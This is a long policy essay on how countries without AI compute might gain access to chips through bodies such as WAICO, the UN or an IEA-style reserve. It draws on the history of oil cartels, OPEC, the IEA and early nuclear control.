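The next model may be harder to get. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China notes that rising training costs and growing risks both give Chinese companies reasons to stop publishing their best work. She thinks Xi is betting that a Shanghai body will attract countries that can't afford American frontier models and dislike following rules they had no part in writing. China's earlier organisations for governing technology have not done especially well, but she considers this offer better than most.

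Others doubt that WAICO adds much. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová writes that it mostly brings together things China already does with individual countries. It could still serve China by opening channels for Chinese AI and building a group of states that back China's positions at the UN. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 fears that it will make state control of information seem normal, and including every government in a body does not by itself give the people they govern a say.

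Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. Hárs notes that Guterres did not explicitly endorse WAICO. He clearly wants every country to have a say in AI governance, but the UN has its own forum for that.

### What the United Nations offers

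In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for a panel of scientists who assess the evidence on AI and for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states that first met in July 2026. The Dialogue gives more countries a voice than WAICO does, and it includes the main holders of compute. But Magliveras points out that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI, and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

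Guterres has gone further than Xi on access. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* reports that he called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with skills, data, "affordable computing power" and local AI industries. In July 2026 he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

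If the fund spent every dollar on H100s at the same price, leaving nothing for buildings, electricity or staff, it could buy about 88,000. That is about 0.4% of what chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Newer chips would give somewhat better value. The benefit would depend on where the chips went. In one place, they could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. If they were spread evenly over 100 countries, each country would get about 880, enough to be useful to universities and ministries but far too few to train a frontier model.

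Money alone would not guarantee delivery of the chips either. The fund would join the same queue as Microsoft and Google, and the US government could still refuse export licences for some of the countries the fund was meant to help.

### Minerals and finished chips

*Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025), a policy paper in *International Affairs*, bases a different proposal on oil, which it argues is a better comparison for chips and AI than the more commonly used nuclear technology. The nuclear comparison, which Belfield uses, draws attention to dangerous uses and inspections, while the oil comparison draws attention to production, natural resources, trade and dealings between governments and private companies. This is an advantage because private companies develop most AI and sell it for ordinary purposes.

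Russell and McGravey want governments to form international regulatory bodies, among other measures, to oversee access to and trade in the raw materials for chips. They hope this would reduce competition between states over limited supplies. Their starting point is how the United States can secure its own access to chips, so they are unlikely allies for countries that have none.

Regulating materials would not allocate compute. Suppose a new body guaranteed every country a fair share of the world's gallium. Kenya, a founding member of WAICO, would receive metal that it could not turn into chips. It would sell the metal, which would end up in the same few factories, and Nvidia and its customers would still decide who got the chips. To allocate compute, an institution would need rules about chips or hours of computing time, and the cooperation of whoever makes or owns the chips.

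Kenya would gain something indirectly, because a material shortage would reduce chip output and the lowest-priority buyers would probably lose out first. At present, though, the main bottlenecks are in manufacturing, not raw materials. The comparison with oil works well for minerals, since ore also lies under many countries, but much less well for chips.

### What non-holders can bargain with

A universal body could demand more if its members had something to withhold. The European Union, for example, can withhold access to its market. Its AI Act puts stricter requirements on riskier uses of AI, and companies that want European customers have to comply. Other governments sometimes copy EU rules, which people call the Brussels effect. Hárs notes that India looked to the AI Act as a template, but thinks delays in carrying out the Act have weakened its influence abroad.

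Control over market access is more useful for setting conditions on products than for obtaining chips. The EU can block a product, but it cannot make a company supply it with chips. Few other countries could copy the EU, because a company can choose not to sell in a small market. The EU is also not purely a non-holder, since ASML is based in one of its member states.

Minerals give countries without compute limited bargaining power. A country that can't refine its own ore must usually sell it to someone who can, so the refiner has most of the leverage. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Just Security, and has already restricted exports.

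Electricity and land are more promising. Just Security cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415. Countries with spare power can ask for something in return for supplying it. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a one-gigawatt data centre in France for the UAE's use, with joint investment of up to $50 billion. The deal includes "virtual data embassies", which give each country secure cloud capacity for its data. France gets investment in exchange for low-carbon computing capacity that the UAE can't yet provide at home.

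Most hosts do worse, supplying the land and electricity while foreign companies keep the chips and the models. A host has the least bargaining power before construction, when the company can still choose another country. Afterwards the building cannot move, and the government can raise taxes or demand a share of the capacity. In a 1971 study of multinational companies, the economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the "obsolescing bargain". With AI the shift may not last, because chips age quickly and a company that dislikes the new terms can decline to install newer chips.

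Some countries without compute can bargain alone. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in a July headline that the United States had relaxed chip curbs on the UAE after the UAE's support in the Iran conflict. Rich or strategically placed countries may therefore see little need for a universal body. If they stayed out, the body would be left with the members that have the least to offer.

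Small countries could also pool their demand. In another invented example, ten countries each want chips worth 100 to them and have a fallback worth 10. The supplier could sell any single order to the next customer for 60. Under Nash's solution, each country keeps 25. If the ten order together, the result depends on how many other buyers are waiting.

| | Supplier's fallback for all ten orders | Left to share | Each country keeps |
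|---|---|---|---|
| Enough buyers waiting to take every order | 600 | 300 | 25 |
| Too few buyers waiting | 400 | 500 | 35 |

Pooling raises each country's share only if the supplier would struggle to replace the whole order. Factories are fully booked, so today's market is closer to the first row. COVAX, which pooled orders for Covid-19 vaccines, is a discouraging precedent. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Richer countries had already signed their own contracts with the manufacturers.

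### Can a body without the holders do anything?

Critics of a universal body can fairly object that it would have no compute to distribute. Only one member of WAICO has much compute, and that member is short of chips. The UN includes most of the countries that have much compute but cannot order any of them to share it.

Even so, countries that pooled their purchases could train models that would take each of them years to train alone, which a better price would not make possible. A country with 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Thirty such countries with a joint data centre could do it in under 100 days and then divide up the time for other work. They could train a model in their own languages without depending on a foreign company to do so. They would still need a supplier willing to sell, a government willing to license the sale, and an agreement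 on which of them would host the machines.

A body could also set common conditions. Its members might agree that no foreign AI company may serve a hospital or a power grid without promising a year's notice before it withdraws. A company might leave one small country that asked for this, but it would be more reluctant to leave forty. However, no contract can stop a company from cutting users off when its government orders it to, as Anthropic did in June. A better, stricter condition would require the buyer to keep a second system ready, on hardware that its own people ran. Keeping the hardware inside the country is not enough if a foreign company runs it. Canada has committed $2 billion to AI infrastructure of its own, but Just Security notes that American cloud providers, which are subject to American law, still operate key facilities there.

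Building a rival supply would take longest. WAICO's members could promise to buy Chinese chips, which would give Huawei a reason to expand. But Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and it would probably supply customers in China first. Members would also come to depend on Beijing instead of Washington. Still, two suppliers would be safer than one if a country could switch between them.

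The objection is therefore mostly right about access, at least while chips are scarce. It is weaker against the demand for protection, because the members could do much of the preparation for a cut-off themselves.

### Several overlapping bodies

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that a "regime complex", meaning several institutions with different members and overlapping work, would govern AI, rather than a single institution. It argued that the problems were too varied, the kinds of actor too many, and the great powers too hostile to one another for one institution to do so. It grouped the institutions' work into four functions, and existing and proposed bodies now cover part of each.

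| Function | Bodies | What they do about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing scientific knowledge | UN scientific panel | Can assess evidence, but has no power over supply |
| Agreeing on norms and standards | UN Global Dialogue, Council of Europe convention, WAICO | Discuss or set rules for AI, without settling who gets chips |
| Widening access and sharing benefits | WAICO, the proposed UN fund | Training and open-source cooperation; the fund would help pay for computing power |
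| Collective security | Pax Silica, the US-China dialogue | Protect members' supply chains; discuss risks and report incidents |

Some of these bodies exist mainly on paper. The Council of Europe's convention on AI would impose legal duties on the states that ratify it, according to GPPi (2026), but Magliveras reports that none had done so by August 2026. In *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has suggested adding a consortium for compute itself, whose purpose would be to track and regulate compute rather than share it out.

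An arrangement like this has advantages for countries without compute. A country can join several bodies at once (Kazakhstan, for example, belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica), and a dispute in one need not stop work in the others. Rules made in one body can also spread to others. Magliveras expects that if WAICO agreed on binding standards, the UN would find them hard to ignore.

But countries with compute can also take each question to the body where they have to concede least. The United States can discuss supply chains in Pax Silica, where it picks the members, and send a delegation to the UN to talk about inclusion. Financial Express reports that the statement from the Shanghai conference called for new international trade rules for AI supply chains. Such rules could in principle protect a buyer from being cut off, but the countries that sell the chips would have to sign them, and almost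 none of those countries has joined WAICO.

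## Whether many owners are what produced oil's institutions

Gretzinger's forecast for compute rests on the claim that states had to bargain over oil because so many of them owned some. Many countries did have oil, but for most of the twentieth century a few foreign companies decided how much the main exporting countries pumped and what to charge for it, because the governments had sold them those rights. In 1901, for example, the shah of Persia gave a British investor, William Knox D'Arcy, a 60-year concession over most of the country in return for cash, shares and 16% of the annual profits. The number of states that had oil is therefore a poor guide to how many parties had any power over it.

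### Private agreements among a few companies

In the 1920s the big oil companies kept undercutting one another. One of the worst price wars was in India, between Standard Oil of New York and a subsidiary of Royal Dutch Shell. In August 1928 the heads of Shell, Anglo-Persian (later BP) and Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon) met secretly at Achnacarry Castle in the Scottish Highlands. They drew up what the encyclopedia entry *As-Is Agreement* calls a cartel, in which each company would keep its existing market share, hence "as is". Their main competitors joined later, and the system came to regulate 85% of crude oil output and 90% of sales of oil products outside the United States, according to *Compagnie Française des Pétroles and the Defense of the Red Line Regime* (Fitzgerald, 1991).

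A few weeks earlier, an overlapping group had made an agreement covering much of the Middle East. Anglo-Persian, Shell, the French company CFP and a group of American firms each took 23.75% of a consortium to develop Iraq's oil, and the remaining 5% went to the Armenian businessman Calouste Gulbenkian. They also promised not to compete with one another anywhere inside a red line drawn around the former Ottoman Empire on the accompanying map. The Red Line agreement was a binding contract, much firmer than anything the members of Pax Silica have signed.

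A few holders had therefore negotiated rules and accepted them, which counts against the idea that holders of a concentrated resource never negotiate. But they negotiated only with each other, and Iraq had no vote in the consortium that controlled its oil.

The agreement was weak because it could not bind outsiders. Standard Oil of California (Socal) struck oil in Bahrain in 1932, and a year later it beat the consortium to a concession in eastern Saudi Arabia. Socal had no sales network in Asia, so the big companies feared it would cut prices to win customers. They tried to buy it out, but CFP was legally entitled to a share of anything they bought inside the red line and wanted something in return for giving up that right. CFP and the French government spent months on the terms while the talks with Socal stalled. In 1936 Socal gave the Texas Company half of its Bahrain and Arabian operations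 in exchange for half of that company's distribution system east of Suez, so the two could produce and sell oil without the cartel.

After the Second World War, seven companies, known as the Seven Sisters, dominated the international oil trade. Five were American, according to American Foreign Relations' *Oil and world power*. In 1949 the seven controlled about 92% of the estimated reserves outside the United States, Mexico and the Soviet Union, according to a 1952 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report. The US government sued the American companies over the cartel, but the case shrank over the years and ended in 1968 without a trial, as the FTC recounts.

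Iran felt the effect of this concentration in 1951, when it nationalised Anglo-Iranian (formerly Anglo-Persian) and the other large companies refused to handle its oil. According to Daniel Yergin's history of the industry, *The Prize* (1991), Iranian output fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day to about 20,000, while the companies made up the loss from wells elsewhere. In 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed Iran's prime minister, and a consortium that included all seven companies took over running the country's oil industry. The companies did what Gretzinger expects holders of compute to do, even though oil lay under many countries.

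### Many wells above one reservoir

The United States had a great many owners because oil there usually belongs to whoever owns the land above it. One reservoir can lie beneath hundreds of properties, and American courts settled ownership of its oil through the rule of capture. Whoever brought the oil to the surface owned it, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land. Yergin traces the rule to English game law, which let a landowner shoot a bird that had flown in from the next estate.

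The resulting race to pump reduced how much oil the owners could recover, because fast pumping releases the underground pressure that pushes oil towards the wells. For example, two owners might share a reservoir that will yield 100 barrels if both pump slowly but only 60 if both pump fast.

| | Neighbour pumps slowly | Neighbour pumps fast |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who pumps slowly gets | 50 | 20 |
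| Owner who pumps fast gets | 60 | 30 |

Each owner gets 10 more barrels by pumping fast, whatever the neighbour does. Both therefore pump fast and end up with 30 barrels each, when they would have had 50 each if both had held back.

In October 1930 a prospector found the huge East Texas field, and hundreds of operators rushed to drain it. Yergin reports that the price of Texas oil fell from about a dollar a barrel in 1930 to 15 cents by the end of May 1931. That August the governor of Texas sent in the National Guard to shut the wells.

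A state agency, the Texas Railroad Commission, then took charge of output. Each month it estimated demand for Texas oil and divided the total among the wells as quotas. Some owners ignored their quotas and smuggled the surplus out of the state. In 1935 Congress banned interstate trade in such oil through a law sponsored by Senator Tom Connally of Texas. The same year, several oil states signed a conservation compact, though each continued to set its own quotas. Texas never required owners in the same field to pool their operations, so much waste continued. But by holding down output, the commission kept prices up and left the country with spare capacity for emergencies.

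East Texas is the clearest case in oil's history of many owners creating a need for rules. They needed rules because they could not stop their neighbours from draining the oil under their land. A government that already had authority over all the owners imposed limits and enforced them with soldiers; the owners did not negotiate them. Neither condition holds for compute between states, because Google's use of its chips does not deplete Microsoft's, and no world government exists to impose limits.

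### The treaty that Texas oilmen defeated

In 1944 Britain and the United States tried to manage world oil somewhat as the commission had managed oil in Texas. The United States then produced about 70% of the world's oil, according to Milner (1989), in *Domestic and International Sources of Cooperation*. If creating rules takes one dominant state, as hegemonic stability theory holds, the conditions for creating them were in place.

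The British wanted an agreement because they expected their position to weaken. They feared that there would be a glut after the war and that the Americans would push into the Middle East alone. Harold Ickes, the US interior secretary, had already tried to have the US government buy the Saudi concession outright. The Americans worried about running short and wanted equal access to Middle Eastern oil.

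Britain and the United States signed the Anglo-American Petroleum Agreement on 8 August 1944. It would have set up a joint commission to recommend how the world's oil industry should develop. Despite America's dominance, the terms were closer to what Britain wanted. The commission could only advise, the principles were vague, and the text did not mention the Middle East and left Britain's restrictions there in place. Milner thinks divisions in Washington weakened the American negotiators.

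Those divisions also defeated the agreement. Small American producers, who sold only at home, thought the commission would let in cheap foreign oil and take over the Texas Railroad Commission's job. Time reported that the president of Sun Oil complained of a "vicious cartel system". The big international companies would support the plan only if it protected them from antitrust law, and they lost interest when the Justice Department offered only a narrow exemption. Senator Connally, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, insisted that the agreement was a treaty and needed the Senate's approval, which it had no hope of getting.

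The governments signed a weaker version in September 1945. Its preamble described it as a first step towards an international conference on a multilateral petroleum agreement, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Petrol Supplies*. The Senate committee eventually recommended it in July 1947, according to the catalogue entry for *Petroleum agreement with Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1947), but the full Senate never ratified it. The British treaty record, UK Parliament's *Petroleum Agreement*, still has no date of entry into force.

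The companies managed the market instead. So the closest the world came to a general oil treaty was a bargain between two governments, made when control was about as concentrated as it has ever been. It failed because of domestic politics in the stronger country. Congress and American firms can also block Washington's attempts to dictate or negotiate terms for compute.

### Five exporters and one exposed company

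Exporting governments taxed the oil companies on an official "posted" price, which the companies set. In August 1960 Standard Oil of New Jersey cut its posted price without asking the governments, and the other large companies followed. Five weeks later, on 14 September, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in Baghdad (Hindustan Times, *What is OPEC, OPEC+*). Venezuela's oil minister, Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, had studied the Texas Railroad Commission and wanted something similar for exporters.

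According to Yergin, OPEC's five founders supplied over 80% of the world's crude oil exports. Much like the makers of AI chips, they were a small group with a large share of the trade. They founded OPEC to gain bargaining power against oil companies that were even more concentrated than they were, not to settle disputes over ownership.

OPEC achieved little in its first ten years beyond discouraging further price cuts, because the companies still ran the oilfields. That changed as the number of companies grew. Smaller firms had been taking concessions, especially in Libya, and in 1970 Libya's new government ordered one of them, Occidental, to cut production. One of the Seven Sisters could have turned to wells in other countries, as they all had in 1951, but Occidental had almost no other oil outside the United States. It asked Exxon for cheap replacement supplies, Exxon refused, and in September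 Occidental accepted higher payments to Libya. The other companies soon had to do the same.

The governments of oil-producing states then took over the oil itself, which they had not controlled before. Algeria and Libya nationalised foreign holdings in 1971, Iraq nationalised the old Red Line consortium's main fields in 1972, and Venezuela took over its industry in 1976. Saudi Arabia bought out the American companies in stages and finished in 1980.

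### The embargo and the buyers' agency

In October 1973, after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, a group of Arab producers imposed an oil embargo for political reasons. Resources' *Forty Years Later* distinguishes this embargo from OPEC's collective decision that month to raise prices. The embargo was largely symbolic, but the real price of oil more than tripled in 1973 and 1974. EBSCO's *Oil embargo and energy crises of 1973 and 1979* describes OPEC taking control of the market from companies that had controlled it for half a century.

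Earlier cut-offs had done less damage. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, and when Arab producers tried an embargo in 1967, American wells pumped more and the companies rerouted their tankers. By 1973 East Texas had no spare capacity left and the Seven Sisters had lost much of their leverage. According to a State Department account in Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo*, both changes made the crisis worse. The companies still spread the shortage fairly evenly among their customers, but governments no longer wanted to depend on them to do so. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed an agency of importing countries.

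In November 1974, sixteen governments agreed to set up the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Programme*, required each member to hold enough emergency reserves to last 60 days without net imports, a minimum later raised to 90 days. Members could meet part of this requirement with spare production capacity or equipment that could switch to another fuel.

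The treaty also set out how to share a shortage. If the group lost 7% of its supply, every member had to cut consumption by 7%. If it lost 12%, the cut was 10%. Reserves would cover whatever gap remained, and each member's part of that drawdown was proportional to its required reserves. A member's "supply right" was

permitted consumption − required drawdown from reserves

Any member with more oil than its supply right had to pass on the excess, and any member with less could claim the difference.

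Take a group of two countries that each use 100 barrels a day. Country A produces 60 and imports 40, and country B produces 20 and imports 80. B then loses 20 barrels of imports, which is 10% of the group's supply.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Oil available after the loss | 100 | 80 |
| Permitted consumption, after a 7% cut | 93 | 93 |
| Drawn from reserves | 2 | 4 |
| Supply right | 91 | 89 |
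| Transfer | gives 9 | receives 9 |

A has lost nothing, yet it gives up 9 barrels and burns 7% less than usual, just like B. B draws twice as much from reserves because it imports twice as much. These terms were demanding, and they were hard to evade because once the agency's staff found that supply had fallen far enough, the measures would take effect automatically unless a special majority of members voted to stop them.

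In practice, members have relied on other methods. Yergin estimates that the Iranian revolution of 1979 removed only 4% to 5% of world supply, less than the 7% trigger. But companies and governments rushed to build up stocks, and the price rose by about 150%. Most of the harm came from panic, which the rule didn't measure. Keohane's *After Hegemony* contrasts this with 1980, when war between Iran and Iraq removed more oil but the agency persuaded members to draw on stocks instead of rushing to buy. Informal coordination seems to have helped more than the formula.

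Domestic politics again got in the way. As Milner points out, American price controls in the 1970s in effect subsidised imported oil while the agency was trying to reduce imports.

The agency gradually moved from sharing oil to releasing it from stocks. The American statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §6272*, treats a July 1984 decision of the agency's governing board as part of the emergency rules, which cover coordinated stock releases. American oil companies at first had antitrust protection only while helping with the allocation system, and Congress extended it to fit the newer policy (Federal Register, 1998). The 7% rule is still in the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* as amended in 2018, but coordinated releases have become the usual response.

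So the sellers and buyers had separate organisations, and neither could bind the other. In 1945 Britain and the United States planned a conference on a multilateral agreement, but it never took place. Exporters and importers negotiated in Paris from 1975 to 1977 but could not agree on energy. No treaty has ever governed oil as a whole.

### The Hormuz crisis

Both bodies faced a severe test in 2026. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025. After war with Iran began on 28 February, exports through the strait fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level, according to The Whistler's *IEA To Release 400 Million Barrels Of Oil Amid Middle East Crisis*.

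Within two weeks, on 11 March, the IEA's 32 members unanimously approved the release of 400 million barrels. The previous record, set after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, was about 182 million. Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* lists contributions of 172 million barrels from the United States, 80 million from Japan and 22.5 million from South Korea. The Nation (Thailand)'s *IEA approves record 400 million-barrel oil release after Iran war disrupts supply* (2026) reports that members had more than 1.2 billion barrels in public reserves and another 600 million that governments required companies to hold.

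The IEA's emergency reserves could not replace the oil that normally passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026) reports in *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* that members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October. That is roughly 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, but in September flows through the strait were still about 9 million barrels a day below the 2025 average. Diesel was especially short, and the agency decided to speed up the remaining releases. The reserves gave countries time and probably calmed the market, but much of the adjustment came from people using less oil. The IEA forecast that world demand would fall by 2.6 million barrels a day in 2026.

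Members also set their own pace according to national circumstances, whereas the 1974 rules called for automatic transfers. China and India, two of the world's largest oil importers, have no stockholding duty under the treaty because the IEA lists them only as association countries.

OPEC had less to offer. Its main tool is the quota, and a quota is of little use when Gulf members cannot ship the oil they already produce. During the crisis it also lost one of its largest members, the United Arab Emirates, which announced on 28 April that it would leave on 1 May. The UAE had about 14% of OPEC's capacity, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie called its exit the most significant fracture in the organisation's history, according to Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC*.

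The UAE had complained about its quotas for years (Domonoske, 2026, *The United Arab Emirates is quitting OPEC oil cartel*). It had invested in capacity that the quotas kept idle, which is the usual reason to leave a cartel. Angola had left at the end of 2023 over a much smaller difference. It wanted to pump 1.18 million barrels a day and was offered 1.11 million, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

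The UAE's exit left OPEC with 11 members, and it may soon have fewer. Venezuela, one of the founders, was considering leaving by August, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Venezuela weighs OPEC exit as producer group faces growing fragmentation* (2026). In November the Trump administration urged Venezuela and Iraq to think about leaving and barred Venezuela from paying its dues, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported, citing Reuters. An outside government is now trying to break up OPEC, which the oil companies had once tried to ignore.

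### Which explanation fits

The record offers three candidates for what produced these rules: dispersed ownership, the loss of control by a few, and shocks.

| Date | Who controlled output | Who made the rule | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | A few Western companies | The same companies | Price wars, and American demands for a share of Iraq |
| 1931–35 | Very many American well owners | State and federal governments | A collapse in prices |
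| 1944–45 | A few companies and two governments | Two governments, without ratification | Wartime fears of shortage and glut |
| 1960 | Seven companies | Five exporting states | A price cut by the companies |
| 1974 | Exporting states | Sixteen importing states | An embargo and a tripling of prices |

Dispersed ownership has the worst record of producing institutions for oil. Only the Texan rules covered a large number of owners, and the government imposed those. Small groups made the international rules, except for the IEA, whose founders joined as buyers. Adding owners weakened rules more often than it produced them. Socal undermined the Red Line Agreement, smaller companies in Libya undermined the Seven Sisters, and the UAE has now weakened OPEC.

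Gretzinger's version still has some merit. If one state had owned all the oil, there would have been no OPEC, because sellers can organise only if there are several of them. But five states were enough to form OPEC, and about as many already supply AI chips.

Shocks explain the rules better than the number of owners does, since one came before every rule in the table. But shocks alone were not enough. The crises of 1956 and 1967 left no lasting organisation of importers, because the companies and American spare capacity could still cope. Importers built one only after a shock that these could not absorb. The end of control by a few therefore explains the IEA, and why OPEC mattered after 1970 when it had barely mattered before. It does not explain the agreements of 1928, which powerful companies made to protect a position they still held.

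This reading rests on five episodes in one industry, and someone who picked other dates might weigh them differently. If it is roughly right, a few holders will probably make agreements with one another while their control lasts, and outsiders will get their own institutions only when the holders lose control or can no longer keep supplies flowing. The outsiders may wait a long time, as Persia did when it signed away its oil in 1901 and helped to found OPEC 59 years later.

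### What a reserve of chips could mean

Countries without compute might find the IEA a more useful model than OPEC. Oil importers set it up without the exporters' consent, and its main protection was emergency oil stocks, which they could buy in advance.

However, a reserve of AI chips would work much less well than an oil reserve. Oil keeps for decades underground, but a stored chip loses value as better ones come out. If the price of a given amount of computing power fell by 30% a year, a reserve that cost $1 billion would be worth about $340 million after three years. The owner would also lose rental income of about $17,500 a year per chip, at an assumed $2 an hour, which is roughly half of what an H100 cost new.

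Oil and compute also differ in how quickly a cutoff does harm. A country that loses its oil imports soon runs out because it burns what it has, whereas a chip embargo takes years to have much effect because the country can keep using the chips it has. The sudden danger with compute is losing access to rented machines and foreign models.

A sensible reserve would therefore consist of working machines. A government could own or reserve capacity in a data centre at home, let universities and companies use it in normal times, and take it back in an emergency to run hospitals, payments and the power grid. The owner could replace the oldest chips each year. The equivalent of the 90-day rule would be a requirement to run essential services for 90 days without any foreign provider. Britain already meets its oil duty in a similar way, since companies hold all of its stocks. About 15% of those stocks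 are in other European countries, according to Eastern Eye's *IEA orders record oil reserve release as Hormuz disruption rattles global markets*. A compute reserve should probably stay at home, because a foreign government could switch off machines on its territory.

The treaty's other two options also have counterparts. Fuel switching would mean maintaining software that can run on several makers' chips, including old ones, and keeping a published model ready to replace a commercial one. This is cheap and looks like the best place to start. Stand-by production would mean a spare chip factory outside Taiwan. It is the only one of these measures that would help much if TSMC stopped producing, but it would be extremely expensive, and the factory's equipment would age as well.

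Members could even share a shortage by the 1974 formula, using hours of computing time instead of barrels. Computing time would be easier to share than oil in one respect, since a country can lend it over a network without shipping anything. But some member needs a surplus to lend. The United States, a major oil producer as well as an importer, supplied 43% of the barrels in the March release. By Epoch AI's count, a compute club without the United States and China would have at most 18% of the world's AI compute to share, and American companies own some of that.

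## What happened with other inputs that one country supplied

For a time, the United States supplied almost all nuclear technology, communications satellites and satellite navigation, at least to countries outside the Soviet bloc. These cases are closer to AI chips than oil, which always had several suppliers, because each depended on technology that other countries could not quickly copy. How well each case compares with AI chips depends on how complete American control was, why the United States offered or refused to set up an international institution, what other countries got, and whether the arrangement lasted after the monopoly ended.

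### An offer to give up the bomb

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to put the technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, set out the terms in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, beginning with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

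This went much further than the recent proposals for an AI agency on the nuclear model, which would leave data centres with their owners. The plan went this far partly because most of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to guess what the owner intended. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that international ownership would remove the guesswork. If only the Authority could legally run such plants, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its owner claimed.

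The designers thought uranium gave them a chokepoint. Without it, no amount of knowledge could produce a bomb, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Meanwhile, the US government was secretly trying to gain control of all the world's exploitable uranium. It gave up after several years, partly because uranium lay in many more places than anyone had known, according to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

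The United States offered to share while it was still the sole holder of the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the scheme that Baruch adapted, had warned that the American advantage "will disappear", and Wu considers this belief a major motive for the offer. Estimates of how long the monopoly would last differed widely. In 1945 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build a bomb, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought 20 years more likely. The first Soviet test came in 1949.

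The choice between those estimates matters a great deal. Suppose that a monopoly is worth 10 a year to its holder, that the arms race after it ends costs the holder 6 a year, and that international control would be worth 0. The numbers are invented. Over 30 years, a monopoly that lasts T years is worth

10T − 6(30 − T)

This comes to −116 if T is 4 and to 140 if T is 20. The holder should prefer international control if it expects its monopoly to end within about 11 years. So a government that trusted Bush and Conant had good reason to make the offer, while one that trusted Groves had good reason to keep its bombs. A holder of compute that fears a race faces a similar choice, which also depends on how long it expects to stay ahead.

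Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to check compliance, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The two sides disagreed about who should take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing the punishment of violators, but the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto in a UN where most members were closer to Washington.

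The talks may never have had a chance. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and knew Truman would not give up the American one.

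Complete control was therefore enough to produce an offer but not an agreement. Baruch could not make refusing worse for Stalin than accepting, because Stalin could refuse and build his own bomb within a few years.

### The fuel bank that never opened

The United States then relied on secrecy. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, its wartime partner. SIPRI finds no sign that this slowed the Soviet programme, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952.

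In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed US policy with "Atoms for Peace", which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy. Its central proposal was an international agency. Governments would give it uranium and other fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) from their stockpiles, and it would store the material and allocate it for peaceful uses. The proposed agency is a close precedent for an institution that would collect compute from its holders and share it out.

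The governments' pledges show how uneven supply was. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, reports that the United States promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need, while the Soviet Union promised 50 and Britain 20. The American pledge was nearly 99% of the total, and the United States also promised to match whatever the others gave.

In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with or without Soviet participation, and in early 1955 it began negotiating a statute with seven friendly countries. The Americans saw little point in handing over their own nuclear material if the Soviets did not contribute, so they began to describe the agency as a clearing house for requests. After the Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, the plan again included a bank of nuclear material. The IAEA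 began work in 1957 with both superpowers as members. This history gives some support to those who would start an AI agency without China, though Fischer thinks the agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years.

Fischer argues that the United States could slow the spread of nuclear technology but not stop it, so it had to decide whether to take the lead in setting conditions. This resembles hegemonic stability theory, in which a dominant state supplies the rules. But the United States was also competing with the Soviet Union for support, and both offered research reactors to allies and developing countries. By the end of 1959, the United States had nuclear agreements with 42 countries.

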